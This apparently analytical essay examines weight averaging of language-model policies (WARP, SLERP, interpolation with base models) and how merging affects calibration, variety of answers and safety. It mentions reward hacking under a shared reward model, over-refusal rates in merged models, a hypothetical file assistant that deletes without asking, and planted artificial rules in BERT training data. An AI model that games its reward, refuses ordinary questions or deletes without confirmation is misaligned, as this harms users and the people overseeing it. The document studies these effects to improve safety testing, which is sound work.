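Suppose M runs start from the same model and each moves the weights by the same distance. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two of the weight changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of the average change, relative to that of a single run, is

√( (1 + (M − 1) · c) / M )

The formula follows from squaring the mean of the changes, as in the variance calculation for averaged runs.

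| Angle between changes | c | Two runs | Four runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) measured angles of about 90 degrees between policies from separate reinforcement-learning runs, although the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. Earlier work they cite found angles of 40 to 80 degrees for supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that supervised runs stay more alike because they all train on the same answers, whereas in reinforcement learning each policy trains on answers it generated. Because the reinforcement-learning policies are at about 90 degrees to each other, an average of four is only about half as far from the starting model as each of them.

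Averaging can shorten the change in weights without weakening the behaviour. Suppose only the first of three weights affects the reward, and two runs change the weights by (1, 7, 0) and (1, 0, 7). The angle between these changes is 89 degrees. Their average, (1, 3.5, 3.5), is 29% shorter than either, but it keeps the full change to the first weight, so the reduction comes entirely from weights that don't affect the reward.

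Averaging weakens a behaviour when the runs produce it through different weights and changes to those weights have no effect below a threshold. Suppose one run teaches a policy to state its sources by raising one weight by 1, another does so by raising a different weight by 1, and neither increase has any effect below 0.8. Averaging the two policies raises each weight by only 0.5, so the averaged policy does not state its sources.

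The same shrinkage can limit reward hacking because it keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. For small weight changes in a fixed direction, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the distance in weights, so halving the weight change cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

A developer could also get a smaller change by stopping a single run earlier or by penalising movement more strongly. An experiment therefore has to compare policies at the same KL to show whether averaging adds anything.

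### The four steps of WARP

Ramé and colleagues designed WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) to achieve higher reward at a given KL divergence, and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's first Gemma model.

WARP first replaces the fixed starting policy as the reference model in the KL penalty with an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from this reference, and each step moves the reference 1% of the way towards the current policy. If the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference stays about 100 steps behind. The penalty therefore discourages sudden changes but allows the policy to move far from its starting point over a long run.

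Without a penalty, the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for a penalty strength of 0.1 and about −0.46 for a weaker penalty of 0.01 (higher is better). With a moving reference and a strength of 0.1, the reward matched that of the weaker penalty at low KL and then rose higher.

The next step merges policies from separate runs, each with its own moving reference. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the weight changes of two policies, Ω the angle between them and λ the share of the second policy. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) gives the merged policy the weights

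θ₀ + ( sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω ) · δ₁ + ( sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ) · δ₂

where θ₀ is the common starting point. If the two changes have the same length, the merged change has that length too. With equal shares, the formula simplifies to the plain mean of the changes multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2). This factor is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees.

In the example with three weights, SLERP changes the weights by about (1.4, 4.9, 4.9). The first weight, the only one that affects the reward, moves 40% further than in either run. Something like this may explain why SLERP policies earned more reward than both of their ingredients, at a slightly higher KL. The plain mean earned less reward than SLERP but had a much lower KL.

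Ramé and colleagues applied the formula separately to each of the model's 28 layers, because the angle varies between layers. Applying it to the full weights instead of the weight changes gave almost the same results as the plain mean, because the full weights of two fine-tuned models are nearly parallel and averaging them loses hardly any length. They also tried the Model Stock rule, but it failed because at angles near 90 degrees it discards nearly everything the policies have learned.

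To merge more than two policies, the team added them one at a time, giving the third a share of one third, the fourth a quarter, and so on. This weights the policies unequally. If four policies' changes are at right angles to each other, the formula multiplies the first two by 0.57, the third by 0.46 and the fourth by 0.38. The team called this extension "certainly suboptimal" but found that results varied little across repeated experiments.

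WARP then interpolates from the merged policy back towards the starting point:

θ(η) = (1 − η) · θ₀ + η · θ_merged

Setting η to 1 keeps the merged policy, and setting it to 0 restores the starting model. As the team reduced η, the KL fell proportionally more than the reward. At a given KL, the interpolated policies earned more reward than checkpoints from the training runs. Merging up to five policies with SLERP before interpolating increased this advantage, so the gain did not come only from moving back towards the starting model. With plain averaging, adding policies mainly lowered the KL, as the shrinkage formula predicts.

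Finally, the procedure repeats. The team usually started two new runs from the model at η = 0.3, and went through five rounds.

### Results and the link to Gemma 2

The team compared the policies' answers with those of three open models from Mistral. A policy's answer scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points if it was slightly better, better or much better than the Mistral model's answer, and −0.5, −1 or −1.5 if it was slightly worse, worse or much worse. The table shows mean scores.

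| Policy | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, release 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Single run with moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first round of WARP improved on the single run by 0.05 to 0.07 points, which is the best indication of how much merging and interpolation contribute. An improvement of 0.06 is equivalent to turning a tie into a slight win in about one of every eight comparisons. Later rounds added less, and progress stopped after the third. By then the team had trained two policies for 23,000 steps each, and it does not report results for a single policy with the same total training.

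The round-3 policy also outperformed Gemma 1.1 on six benchmarks. For example, it scored 66.8 on school mathematics, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and 57.6 on general knowledge, compared with 56.4. These differences don't isolate the effect of averaging, because Gemma 1.1 was trained differently.

Some of the extra reward in the reward curves could come from reward hacking, because Ramé and colleagues trained and scored the policies with the same reward model, the largest they had. They acknowledge that this model reflects human preferences accurately only at low KL. The experiments on averaged reward models had used a separate, larger reward model as a check.

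*Gemma 2* cites WARP for its averaging, but the Gemma Team averaged runs with different hyperparameters, while the policies in WARP differed only in the order of the prompts. *Gemma 2* also doesn't mention spherical interpolation, a moving reference or repeated rounds, so it is unclear from the citation how much of WARP's procedure Google used in its released models.

### Interpolating with the starting model

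Interpolating towards the starting point also works with a single run. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for image models in 2022 as WiSE-FT. Fine-tuning had made the models better on images like the training data but less robust to others. Interpolating between the weights before and after fine-tuning recovered accuracy under distribution shift without reducing it on images like the training data.

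Post-training can cause a similar problem in language models. It makes them more helpful but can reduce their other abilities, which researchers call the alignment tax. To reduce this tax, Lin and colleagues interpolated between a pre-trained model and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). They measured the tax by accuracy and by perplexity on held-out text.

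In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and also measured calibration. They grouped a model's answers by confidence, took the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.3.

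Post-training raised this error on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, in all seven Gemma and Qwen models with reported values. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, while accuracy hardly changed. The table shows results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using SLERP. BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

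| Share of post-trained model | BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard, calibration error | MMLU-Pro, accuracy | MMLU-Pro, calibration error | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 54.31% | 0.022 | 42.35% | 0.024 | 19.41 |
| 0.5 | 61.74% | 0.146 | 44.07% | 0.265 | 47.50 |
| 0.7 | 62.63% | 0.202 | 43.22% | 0.352 | 55.45 |
| 0.9 | 62.45% | 0.260 | 41.43% | 0.430 | 76.16 |
| 1 (post-trained model) | 63.27% | 0.325 | 39.82% | 0.533 | 77.08 |

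On BIG-Bench Hard, the halfway model has less than half the calibration error of the post-trained model and loses only 1.5 points of accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, it is more accurate than either model it came from. But on IFEval it scores 29.6 points lower than the post-trained model, losing about half of what post-training had added. Hu and colleagues recommend equal shares as a default that works well across benchmarks. That may be reasonable for answering multiple-choice questions, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant that has to follow instructions.

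A share of 0.9 lowered the IFEval score by less than one point but removed only a fifth of the calibration error on BIG-Bench Hard. Even this mixture lost about two thirds of the post-trained model's improvement on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B did better at the same share. Its calibration error on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 0.198 to 0.074, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.7% to 51.0%.

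These results are consistent with the earlier finding that averaging CLIP runs with different seeds did not improve calibration. Those runs had all been fine-tuned, so they could share the same overconfidence. Interpolating with a base model brings in weights from a model that was well calibrated.

A developer who only wants better probabilities can instead rescale the post-trained model's raw scores without weakening its ability to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues object that rescaling requires labelled examples for each task.

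Moving in the opposite direction, beyond the post-trained model, severely damaged performance. Increasing the factor multiplying the weight change from 1.1 to 2 lowered the model's IFEval score from 75.4 to 10.3 and its accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%. SLERP in WARP also lengthens a weight change, but only to restore the length that averaging removed.

### Reasoning and the variety of answers

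A policy that always answers in the same way wastes repeated attempts. Developers often let a reasoning model attempt a problem several times and then select an answer, for instance by majority vote. For a problem that the model solves with probability ρ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10% of the time. On a single attempt, B does better, with a mean of 55% against A's 50%. With four attempts at each problem, A reaches 94% and B only 67%, because B gains nothing from further attempts at the first problem.

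In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning pushed models towards the second pattern. They trained small Gemma and Qwen models on mathematics for ten passes over the data and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@k for larger k peaked early and then declined. A model's solutions to the same problem increasingly had the same final answer, the same sequence of calculations and similar wording.

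The team then averaged the latest checkpoint with one from the end of the first pass, giving them equal weight. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. When a majority vote or a reward model chose among several solutions to competition problems, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the late checkpoint. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, also produced more varied answers but lowered Pass@1.

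Averaging before reinforcement learning helped as well. The team continued training from the early, late and averaged checkpoints, rewarding correct final answers. The policy that started from the averaged model reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than the other two. The late checkpoint improved slowly because it sampled too few different solutions for training to reinforce.

A simplified model of reinforcement learning from Dang and colleagues suggests why this starting point matters. In the model, a policy chooses between several equally good strategies and a bad one. Without a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, whichever good strategy earns reward first by chance becomes more likely, earns more reward, and eventually displaces the others. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions. In both cases, training fails to bring back a strategy that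 supervised fine-tuning has nearly eliminated.

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters and tested them on the kind of problem they were trained on. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a broad collection of mathematics, science and coding solutions. Its Pass@k didn't decline, though growth slowed early, and averaging with an earlier checkpoint still improved both measures. Each average combined supervised checkpoints from a single run, so the results don't show the effect of averaging separate policies after reinforcement learning.

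Hu and colleagues found that interpolation can also restore variety after post-training. On a test of giving many different responses to open-ended prompts, some mixtures of the base and post-trained Gemma 3 balanced variety and usefulness better than the post-trained model alone. On a test of predicting how groups of people will respond to survey questions and other tasks, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the base model.

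Averaging several policies could also restore variety if each had settled on a different strategy. Suppose one policy chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and another chooses them with probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. If averaging the weights roughly averages the policies' raw scores, the resulting policy chooses A and B about 45% of the time each and C about 11%. But if both policies had settled on A, their average would favour A as strongly as they do. This is more likely when the policies share a starting point, because they inherit the same preferences.

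### Reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds or settings

Policies from separate reinforcement-learning runs can differ greatly, so there should be a lot of variation for averaging to cancel. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes policies trained with two reward objectives, accuracy and faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. Its measure of behavioural dependence presumably reflects how much a policy's actions depend on its written reasoning.

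| Reward objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The mean is higher for the faithfulness objective, but changing only the seed shifted the result for the accuracy objective by up to 0.18 and reversed its sign. A developer who trained each policy once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which objective was better. The experiment did not average the policies, and the nearly right angles in WARP do not settle whether averaging would preserve a behaviour that varies this much.

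*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merged two Qwen3 policies trained for different tasks, once with TIES and once with a variant of RAM, the method K2-Horizon uses in part of its network. It tested the models in AppWorld, where a model has to complete everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. All the trained models beat the base model, but the tests found no significant difference between either merged model and one trained on both tasks together.

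K2-Horizon lacked this comparison with a joint training run. The result is encouraging for developers who want to train specialists separately, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. The paper limits its conclusion to what the benchmark can detect. The result also provides little evidence about averaging runs on the same task.

WARP seems to be the closest published test of averaging runs that differ only in their seed or hyperparameters, and it compares the full procedure with a single run rather than with the best of several. The Tülu 3 experiment compared averages with the best seed, but only after supervised fine-tuning. There seems to be no such comparison for DPO either, although Meta and the Bielik team average models at that stage.

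A controlled comparison would train several policies from one starting point and select the best on held-out prompts. It would then interpolate that policy towards the starting point and compare it with a plain average and a SLERP merge of all the policies, all at the same KL. A judge independent of the reward model would have to score the answers. A longer single run would show whether training more policies was a better use of the extra computation.

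## Safety behaviour after averaging

Post-training also teaches an assistant to refuse dangerous requests, to answer harmless ones that only look dangerous, and to admit when it doesn't know something. An equal average of two models sets every weight halfway between their values, but the averaged model's behaviour in these areas may not be halfway between theirs. So a developer who has tested each original model for safety still has to test the averaged one.

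### Behaviours that switch on at a threshold

Suppose an assistant that manages files asks for confirmation before deleting anything, but only if an internal signal exceeds a threshold. The signal's strength is 0.9 in one ingredient, 0.3 in another and 0.6 in their average. The averaged model asks first if the threshold is 0.5, but deletes files without asking if it is 0.7. At either threshold the first ingredient asks and the second doesn't, so testing the ingredients can't show whether the averaged model will ask. Even if both ingredients ask, their average may not, because they may do so through different weights, like the two policies that stopped stating their sources once averaged.

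The threshold probably differs between requests. If 100 dangerous requests have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, models with strengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 refuse 90, 30 and 60 of them, in exact proportion to the averaging weights. If all the thresholds lie between 0.65 and 0.85, the same models refuse 100, 0 and 0. A score can therefore change smoothly with the averaging weights even when responses to individual requests change suddenly.

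Hu and colleagues mixed post-trained models with their base models, in shares from 0.1 to 0.9, and measured two aspects of safety. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, safety on ToxiGen fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so a flat score doesn't show that the model still refuses to share it.

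Such a mixture could be less safe than its base model, although Hu and colleagues argue that it is always at least as safe. A base model often follows instructions too poorly to help much with a harmful request, so a mixture that follows them well and refuses only slightly more often could do more harm. Averaging runs of one pipeline carries less of this risk because all of them have had safety training.

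### One unsafe ingredient

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues merged language models that differed in speciality and safety. They found that popular merging methods passed on a model's poor safety along with its expertise. Some methods use sample data to choose each model's share, so the team treated safety as another skill and added synthetic safety examples to that data. The resulting models were safer and still did well in their specialities.

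The learned recipe for setting each run's share of the average can also use safety examples, and the greedy recipe can reject any run that makes the average less safe. Selecting on capability alone might even favour unsafe runs, because refusing too often lowers a run's score on ordinary questions but refusing too rarely does not.

Specialist models from different developers can have had very different amounts of safety training. Runs that differ only in their hyperparameters learn from the same safety examples, so they are unlikely to differ as much unless one run went wrong. Models trained on different versions of the data are closer to the situation Hammoud and colleagues studied, because a quality filter could accidentally remove many of the refusals, much as Meta's strict filter removed difficult coding problems. Using models from outside the team adds the risk that someone has deliberately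 corrupted them.

Merging with a safer model can also make a less safe one safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates between the weight change of a specialist and that of a safety-trained assistant. This made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance substantially safer, and they lost little or nothing on tests of their own fields. Morrison and colleagues made an assistant much safer by adding the weight change of a model specialised in refusal, and this caused few needless refusals. How safe the merged model is depends on the models and their shares, so the developer has to measure it.

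### Biases and memorised text

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) examined which learned rules remain after averaging. They fine-tuned six copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different artificial rule in each copy's training data. One rule, for example, tied the correct label to the order of two special tokens. Each copy followed its own rule with more than 95% accuracy. The average of all six followed each rule about as often as expected by chance, and classified ordinary reviews slightly more accurately than the individual copies did.

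The team then gave two models one shared rule and one unique rule each. The averaged model kept the shared rule, with a small loss of accuracy, and mostly lost the two unique ones. An analysis of the weights suggested that this happens because models tend to store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones.

A second experiment used tweets by authors of known age and gender. In one training set, men had written 80% of the tweets with a positive label and 20% of the rest. The other set had the same imbalance between young and old authors. The table shows how much the classifiers' predictions differed between the two groups of authors.

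| Bias | Biased model | Averaged model | One model trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Gender | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

Averaging removed more than 60% of each bias and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Joint training reduced bias about as much and was more than two points more accurate than the averaged model. Combining the data dilutes the imbalances. If the sets are equally large, men wrote only 65% of the positive tweets in the combined set. The two rows for the averaged model give the age-biased model different shares, 0.3 and 0.4, which Zaman and colleagues chose after measuring the biases, so a single averaged model may not achieve both results.

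To test memorisation, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, three times, each time on 3,000 news passages, 1,000 of which were common to all three runs. The memorisation score compares how probable a passage is under the original GPT-2 and under the fine-tuned model. It is 1 for a model that has memorised nothing and falls as memorisation increases.

| Model | Passages seen by one run | Passages seen by all runs | Perplexity on new articles |
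|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.50 |
| Single runs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.25–35.81 |
| Averaged model | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 | 30.63 |
| One model trained on everything | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.45 |

Averaging reduced memorisation of passages that only one run had seen but barely reduced memorisation of shared passages. A model trained jointly on all the data memorised the shared passages less than the averaged model did. The models were badly overtrained, since all of them predicted new articles worse than the original GPT-2 did.

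Runs that differ only in their hyperparameters train on the same text, so averaging them should do very little to protect personal information in it. If two data versions are 95% identical, averaging would reduce memorization only of text in the 5% that differs. Removing private details from the data would work better. The same applies to biases, because most biases in a training set will be present in every version of it.

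Averaging also weakens unshared behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Suppose only the newest of four data versions contains refusals for a new kind of fraud. An equal average of the four resulting models may lose those refusals, as the p² calculation for reward models also suggests. BERT and GPT-2 are small and old, and the planted rules were artificial, so the size of the effect in a current assistant is unknown.

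### Weighting helpfulness against harmlessness

Developers can use shares deliberately to adjust the balance between helpfulness and caution. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained four models with DPO from the same starting point. One learned to prefer the more helpful answer in each pair, and another learned the opposite from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The other two did the same for harmlessness. The difference between two opposite models is a preference vector, and the final model is

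θ_final = θ₀ + η_help · (θ_help⁺ − θ_help⁻) + η_harm · (θ_harm⁺ − θ_harm⁻)

where θ₀ is the starting model and each η sets the strength of a preference. The main experiments set both to 1, so this is an addition of weight changes and not an average.

The comparison included Reward Soup, a true average of two policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the last column shows how often each model refused ordinary factual questions.

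| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two policies | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| One DPO run that puts safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |

The averaged model was the most harmless of the three but refused nearly one ordinary question in five. Human judges also found the preference-vector model much more helpful than the averaged model, but somewhat less harmless. The training algorithm may explain more of these results than the merging method. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors from PPO runs instead of DPO runs, the resulting model refused 69.8% of the ordinary questions.

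Adding a vector for one preference can lower a model's scores on others. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that already had vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, adding one for supportive counselling lowered the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.91. The honesty score fell from −1.17 to −1.86, below the starting model's −1.58, although the new vector was not meant to affect honesty. Tests of the model's counselling skill alone would not have revealed either drop.

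Runs of one pipeline usually train towards all these preferences together, so changing each run's share of the average gives much less control over the balance between them. It gives some control if one data version contains more refusals or if one run trained for longer. Liang and colleagues found that mean scores changed smoothly as they varied each η from −1 to 1. Gradual adjustment is therefore plausible, although the model may still switch abruptly between refusing and answering a particular prompt.

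### How much safety varies between runs

The random seed alone can change how often a fine-tuned model complies with dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general instructions without safety examples. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested every model on 440 dangerous requests after each of five passes over the data. All the fine-tuned models complied more often than the originals. In the most extreme case, two Llama runs complied with 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes.

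Part of this range is measurement noise. At a true rate of 78%, the standard error of one score is at most about 2 points, so five equally harmful models would on average span up to 4.6 points by chance. The nine-point range was also the largest of many ranges. Fraser and colleagues tested one unchanged model five times and found enough variation to affect a researcher's conclusions.

Their training data contained nothing to maintain refusals, so the seed may have mattered more than it would in a normal pipeline. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points at any of twelve matched points in training. The rate of refusing harmless prompts that look dangerous differed by up to 8 percentage points. Longer training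 could also reduce needless refusals while increasing harmful compliance, so runs with different numbers of passes over the data may balance the two differently.

There is less evidence on data versions. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) reports harmlessness scores of 96.55, 96.55 and 98.28 for a 13-billion-parameter model trained with three independently generated sets of starting examples. These scores fit a test of 58 questions, on which 96.55 and 98.28 are one answer apart. The first two models have identical scores in all four categories but different overall scores, so at least one entry must be wrong. The results are consistent with stable safety, but the test is too small to detect moderate differences.

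Models' weights can also look more alike than their trained preferences are. Liang and colleagues compared three seeds by the cosine of the angle between their weight changes. For DPO, every cosine was at least 0.998, so averaging would cancel almost nothing. For PPO, the cosine was 0.896 for models trained towards harmlessness and 0.877 for models trained away from it. The harmlessness vectors, which are the differences between these two kinds of model, had a cosine of only 0.208. The two kinds probably shared a large weight change that had little to do with harmlessness, and the subtraction removed that shared change.

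The earlier shrinkage formula implies that averaging three such PPO runs would keep about 96% of the length of the change towards harmlessness, but only 69% of the length of the harmlessness vector. So the overall change in weights would look well preserved even though the part most specific to the preference had shrunk by almost a third. The formula doesn't show how much of the lost length was noise and how much affected refusals.

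No published experiment seems to test whether averaging narrows the spread in safety between seeds. If refusal rates changed in proportion to the weights and the seeds' effects were independent, averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation by 55%. If a behaviour instead appears only above a threshold strength, averaging makes the more common outcome more common still. Suppose the behaviour's strength is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The behaviour then appears in 69% of single runs and 84% of averages of four. With a mean of 0.4, it appears in 31% of single runs and 16% of averages, so averaging makes the behaviour more predictable but also less likely to appear.

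A direct test could be to train 20 runs with different seeds, average them in five separate groups of four, and compare the spread of the averages with that of the single runs. Each model would need to be tested repeatedly on the same requests so that measurement noise doesn't hide the difference.

### Checks on an averaged model

Screening every model before averaging has some experimental support. Hammoud and colleagues found that an unsafe specialist could make the merged model unsafe, and the seed experiments show that one run can be safe when another with the same settings is not. Screening should cover needless refusals as well as dangerous answers, because needless refusals varied more in *Safety for Whom?*. A run that fails is best left out unless the developer has tested the average and found that it doesn't have the same fault.

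Results from merging specialist models also support choosing runs and their shares of the average on safety as well as capability, but for runs of one pipeline the case rests on reasoning. A fixed minimum for each safety measure seems preferable to a combined score, in which a gain in mathematics could offset a loss in refusals. Small safety tests are noisy, like other small validation sets, so a slight difference between two averaged models is weak evidence that one is safer.

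The evidence is strongest for testing the final averaged model. Hu and colleagues found that two safety measures responded differently to the same shares, and Liang and colleagues found that adding one preference reduced honesty. Using several measures is better than relying on one. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes borderline answers from plain merges that passed a toxicity filter even though other measures showed the model moving away from its safety-trained ingredient. AlignMerge's merging method uses some of those other measures, so they are not fully independent evidence. In a simpler example from Fraser and colleagues, a model technically complied with a request for hate speech but wrote something essentially harmless.

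Even if the averaged model complies with none of 440 dangerous requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The model needs another safety test after any later fine-tuning, because Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless instruction data increased compliance with dangerous requests.

The case for keeping a record of the ingredients is based on reasoning alone. A useful record lists each ingredient's share of the average, seed, hyperparameters, data version, safety scores and the location of its saved weights. If the averaged model later starts giving unsafe answers, the developer can rebuild it without a suspect run and repeat the same tests. Without the saved weights, the developer might have to retrain several of the runs to find the cause.
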